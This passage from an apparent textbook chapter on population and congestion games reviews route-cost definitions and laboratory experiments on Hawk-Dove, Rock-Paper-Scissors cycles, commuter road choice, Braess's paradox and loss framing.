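A natural approach is to define the cost of a route as its expected disutility. The result is still a population game with continuous costs, so an equilibrium exists and the variational inequality applies. But it may no longer be a congestion game, because disutility need not add up across links. If disutility is the square of travel time, for example, an extra driver on a shared bridge raises the disutility of a long route by more than that of a short one, so the symmetry test fails and Beckmann's function is no longer a potential. Exponential disutility, one form of risk aversion, avoids this problem if the delays on different links are independent. Each link's random delay then has a fixed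 equivalent that drivers consider equally bad, and these equivalents add up along a route.

Some costs do not add up along a route even without risk. How fast data can travel through a network, for example, depends on the most congested link on its route. Cole and colleagues (2011) show that if a route costs as much as its worst link, the price of anarchy can grow with the size of the network, even when link costs are linear and all traffic has the same origin and destination. The 4/3 bound still holds, however, for the equilibria that ordinary shortest-path routing protocols produce.

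## Laboratory experiments with population games

### Paying people against the average

An experimenter can turn a payoff matrix into a population game by paying each participant the average of what she would earn against every other participant, a method economists call mean matching. In the Hawk-Dove game that Oprea and colleagues used, a Hawk gets 0 against a Hawk and 15 against a Dove, while a Dove gets 3 against a Hawk and 9 against a Dove. In a group of 12 with eight Hawks, each Hawk faces seven other Hawks and four Doves, so she earns 15 × 4/11, or about 5.45.

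Under random pairing, a subject who plays Hawk would get 15 about a third of the time and 0 otherwise. She would average 5.18 with Dove, and a difference of 0.27 between the two strategies' averages is hard to notice when single outcomes differ by 15. Mean matching removes this luck by giving each subject her average payoff against all the others. According to Oprea and colleagues, Daniel Friedman compared the two methods in 1996 and found that groups converge more crisply under mean matching.

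Experiments with roads need no matching, because travel time depends directly on how many people choose each road.

### Hawk-Dove with one population and with two

The theory predicts that a single population will settle at the mixed equilibrium, which is two-thirds Hawk with these payoffs, and that two populations will separate into Hawks and Doves. Friedman's 1996 experiments gave little support to the second prediction. His two populations played 10 to 16 rounds and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases.

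Oprea and colleagues let people adjust in continuous time instead. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10, and each session had 20 two-minute periods. Students started each period with a random strategy and could then switch as often as they liked. In half of the periods each student played against all the others, and in the other half only against the six in the other group. The instructions described both arrangements, but the students did not know which was in force.

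| At the end of a period | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share playing Hawk | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between the two groups' Hawk shares | 21 points, by chance | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Total payoff, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The single population reached the equilibrium share within seconds. The two populations moved in the predicted direction but did not reach the prediction within two minutes. The Hawkish group came closer, probably because it had more to gain. Someone who faces only Doves earns 6 more as a Hawk, while someone who faces only Hawks earns 3 more as a Dove.

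The random starts also affected which group became Hawkish. In some periods, one group started above two-thirds Hawk and the other below. The same group became Hawkish again in 17 of 19 cases when the start matched the previous period's outcome, but in only 9 of 20 when the start reversed it.

In the single population, individual behaviour was less orderly than average behaviour. At any moment only about 60% of students were using the strategy with the higher payoff, and this didn't improve with time. The two payoffs were almost the same, so students had little reason to care which strategy they used. Many students specialised in one strategy, so the population was closer to a mix of Hawks and Doves than to one in which everybody randomises.

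### Cycles in Rock-Paper-Scissors

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) tested whether people's choices cycle when the best response dynamic does. They used three games with the same equilibrium, in which the strategy shares are 25%, 25% and 50% and everyone earns 48. In the stable game, a win earns 30 or 60 more than a draw and a loss earns 6 or 12 less. In the two unstable games, a win earns 6 or 12 more than a draw and a loss earns 30 or 60 less.

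The best response dynamic converges to equilibrium in the stable game. In the unstable games it approaches a triangular cycle, whose average over time differs slightly from the equilibrium. The cycle should run counterclockwise in one unstable game and clockwise in the other.

Each of the 11 sessions had eight participants and 25 periods of three minutes. Participants clicked on a triangle to choose any mixture of the three strategies, and colours on the triangle showed what each mixture would currently earn against the group's average. In the "slow" version, a participant's mixture moved gradually towards the point she had clicked, taking ten seconds to get from one corner to another.

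| Slow version | First strategy | Second strategy | Third strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, all games | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| Stable game, observed | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| First unstable game, cycle average | 24.2% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| First unstable game, observed | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
| Second unstable game, cycle average | 31.0% | 24.2% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
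| Second unstable game, observed | 30.3% | 24.0% | 45.7% | 48.8 |

The averages are within about six percentage points of equilibrium, although statistical tests reject an exact match in every case. In the unstable games, the observed shares deviate from equilibrium toward the cycle average.

Behaviour did not settle, however. In a typical period of an unstable game, the group went around the equilibrium about ten times, in the predicted direction. The stable game also produced cycles, which persisted although the theory had predicted that they would die out. They were smaller than in the unstable games and usually shrank from the first period of a block to the last, but the group remained about 0.10 from equilibrium, for example at shares of 32%, 25% and 43%. Cason and colleagues show in simulations that imprecise best responses can sustain such cycles if people adjust in large steps. They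 developed this explanation after seeing the data.

Earlier experiments had not found cycles. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) added a fourth strategy, "Dumb", to Rock-Paper-Scissors, paired participants at random for 80 or more rounds, and got noisy data. Random pairing cannot fully explain the lack of cycles, because a study by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy also reported none, and it used mean matching in groups of eight, with everyone choosing simultaneously once per round. In the version of the 2013 experiment with simultaneous rounds, the stable game also showed no significant cycles. But a later reanalysis corrected the method of counting cycles and found significant ones in all the simultaneous versions. *Eigenmanifold in Game* (2026) continues the work on cycles in human play with experiments on continuous strategies.

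### Two roads for 200 rounds

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 + 2n units of time and the side road 12 + 3n, where n is the number of drivers on that road. The payoff was 40 minus travel time. At equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road, so both roads take 30 units and everybody earns 10.

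The average number on the side road was 5.98 in the six sessions where drivers learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 in the six where they learved both times. Yet the number varied from round to round until the end, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9 drivers. This variation affects what drivers earn. If eight take the side road instead of six, they earn 4 each while those on the main road earn 14.

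About a quarter of the drivers changed roads in each round. Selten and colleagues reject the explanation that everyone was randomising. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, there would be 72% more road changes than they observed and an average of 5.7 drivers on the side road.

In the experiment, 44% of drivers were classified as "direct" responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad payoff, and 14% as "contrary" responders, who tended to leave after a good payoff, perhaps because they expected others to crowd in. Drivers who changed roads more often earned less on average. Reporting both travel times reduced the fluctuations only slightly. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a more recent experiment on the effects of traffic information.

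### Braess's paradox

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested whether people use a new link that makes everyone's trip longer. Their first experiment used groups of 18 and the usual network, with two links that cost ten times the number of drivers on them and two that always cost 210. At equilibrium without the new link, nine drivers take each of the two routes, at a cost of 300 each. At equilibrium with it, all 18 use the new link and the cost rises to 360 each. Drivers received 420 points a round minus their cost, so the new link cuts their equilibrium earnings from 120 points to 60.

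Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and three played in the reverse order. The order made no difference. In *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game*, Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues (2007) report that without the link, an average of very close to nine players took each route, and that by round 40 with the link, all the players used it. In *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, Gisches and Rapoport (2012) describe the convergence as slow, with variations in traffic declining only gradually.

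This network is an easy test for the theory. A congestible link costs at most 180, when all 18 drivers use it, while the fixed link it replaces costs 210. The new route therefore costs less whatever the other drivers do, just as defecting is always better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gisches and Rapoport tested a harder network, with four routes and two new links, in which the best route depends on other drivers' choices. The new links raise the equilibrium cost from 190 to 240. Ten groups of 18 played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without. Players in five groups saw everyone's choices, and players in the other five saw only the traffic on their own route. Average choices converged to equilibrium in both conditions.

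Aoki and colleagues also repeated the simple-network experiment with 144 students in Japan. In their control groups, average earnings fell from 95.5 points a round to 46.5 when the link opened, compared with equilibrium values of 100 and 40. A few participants kept using other routes to the end. Before trying the link, 83 of the 144 students said they would prefer the network that had it, but only ten did after 40 rounds with it.

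### Losses or gains

In all the road experiments, earnings are a fixed amount minus costs. In theory the amount doesn't affect the equilibrium. Rapoport and colleagues used 420 points and Aoki and colleagues 400, with similar results, but equilibrium earnings were positive in both. With 330 points, drivers in equilibrium would gain 30 a round without the link and lose 30 with it.

Coordination games provide some evidence that the sign of payoffs can matter. In *Loss-avoidance and forward induction in experimental coordination games*, Cachon and Camerer (1996) studied groups that at first settled on inefficient equilibria. Charging players a fee large enough that they would lose money in those equilibria led the groups to better ones. An optional fee may work because paying it signals an intention to reach a better equilibrium. But a compulsory fee, which can't signal intent, also worked,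 so Cachon and Camerer conclude that people expect others to avoid strategies that always lose money. The compulsory fee did not have this effect in a variant where the lowest effort in the group determines the result.

Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda, in *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection*, obtained a related result with three versions of the Stag Hunt that differed only by a constant added to every payoff. In this game, two players do best if both choose a risky option. Play in the three versions was hard to tell apart in the first round but diverged over time, and the significant differences were in the direction that loss avoidance predicts. The published version, *Payoff Levels, Loss Avoidance, and Equilibrium Selection in Games with Multiple Equilibria*, notes that the constant is irrelevant in theory only if payoffs measure expected utility. Whether it matters when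 payoffs are in money is an empirical question.

The experiments above changed how much money people won or lost. *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing* (Poulsen and Saral, 2018) changed only how the outcomes were described and kept the final amounts the same. Players tried to choose the same label out of two, one of which was the more obvious choice. Describing the outcomes as losses made them less likely to coordinate on the obvious label, especially when stakes were high. Cachon and Camerer's fee, by contrast, improved coordination.

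All of these games have several equilibria, so a small change in what people expect others to do can lead to a different equilibrium. Loss framing is likely to have a smaller effect on a congestion game with a single equilibrium, although it could still change how quickly people switch roads.

### Is a group of 12 a population?

The main objection to these experiments is that 8, 12 or 18 people are not a continuum, but this makes little difference to the equilibrium itself. Oprea and colleagues calculate that with 12 players the only pure equilibrium has eight Hawks, the continuum share of two-thirds. With ten players, a pure equilibrium has six or seven. Under mean matching, a participant's own switch doesn't change the share of Hawks she faces, whereas a driver who moves to Selten's side road adds 3 units to its travel time.

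A more serious concern is that people in a small group can influence what others do later. Gisches and Rapoport point out that in a repeated game, players who see everyone's choices may be able to sustain a better outcome than the one-round equilibrium by threatening to punish deviations. Friedman and Oprea found very high rates of cooperation between pairs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in continuous time. Friedman's 1996 experiments also found more behaviour of this kind, which is inconsistent with the evolutionary theory, in groups of fewer than six.

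Groups of 12 to 20 have behaved differently. The single Hawk-Dove population stayed at a mixture that earned 55% of the possible total, and Oprea and colleagues saw no excess of Doves. Aoki and colleagues describe an experiment by Rapoport, Mak and Zwick in which twelve groups of 20 students in Hong Kong all converged on the new link in Braess's network, although splitting evenly between the old routes would have doubled their earnings.

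Rapoport, Mak and Zwick also used groups of 10 and 40, with the same link costs. But adding drivers to a fixed network also changes the game. With 10 drivers the new link lowers the equilibrium cost from 260 to 200, and with 20 it raises the cost from 310 to 400. With 40 it changes the cost little, from 410 to between 410 and 420. An experimenter who wanted to approach a continuum would have to reduce each driver's effect on travel times as the group grows.

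A referee of the Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment noted that slow adjustment gives the average of eight people the inertia of a large population. It is less clear whether the fluctuations in Selten's experiment would disappear in a large population. Their standard deviation was about 9% of the drivers. If drivers' choices varied independently, this would fall below 1% with 1,800 drivers. If many drivers reacted the same way to the same news, large swings could persist at any population size.
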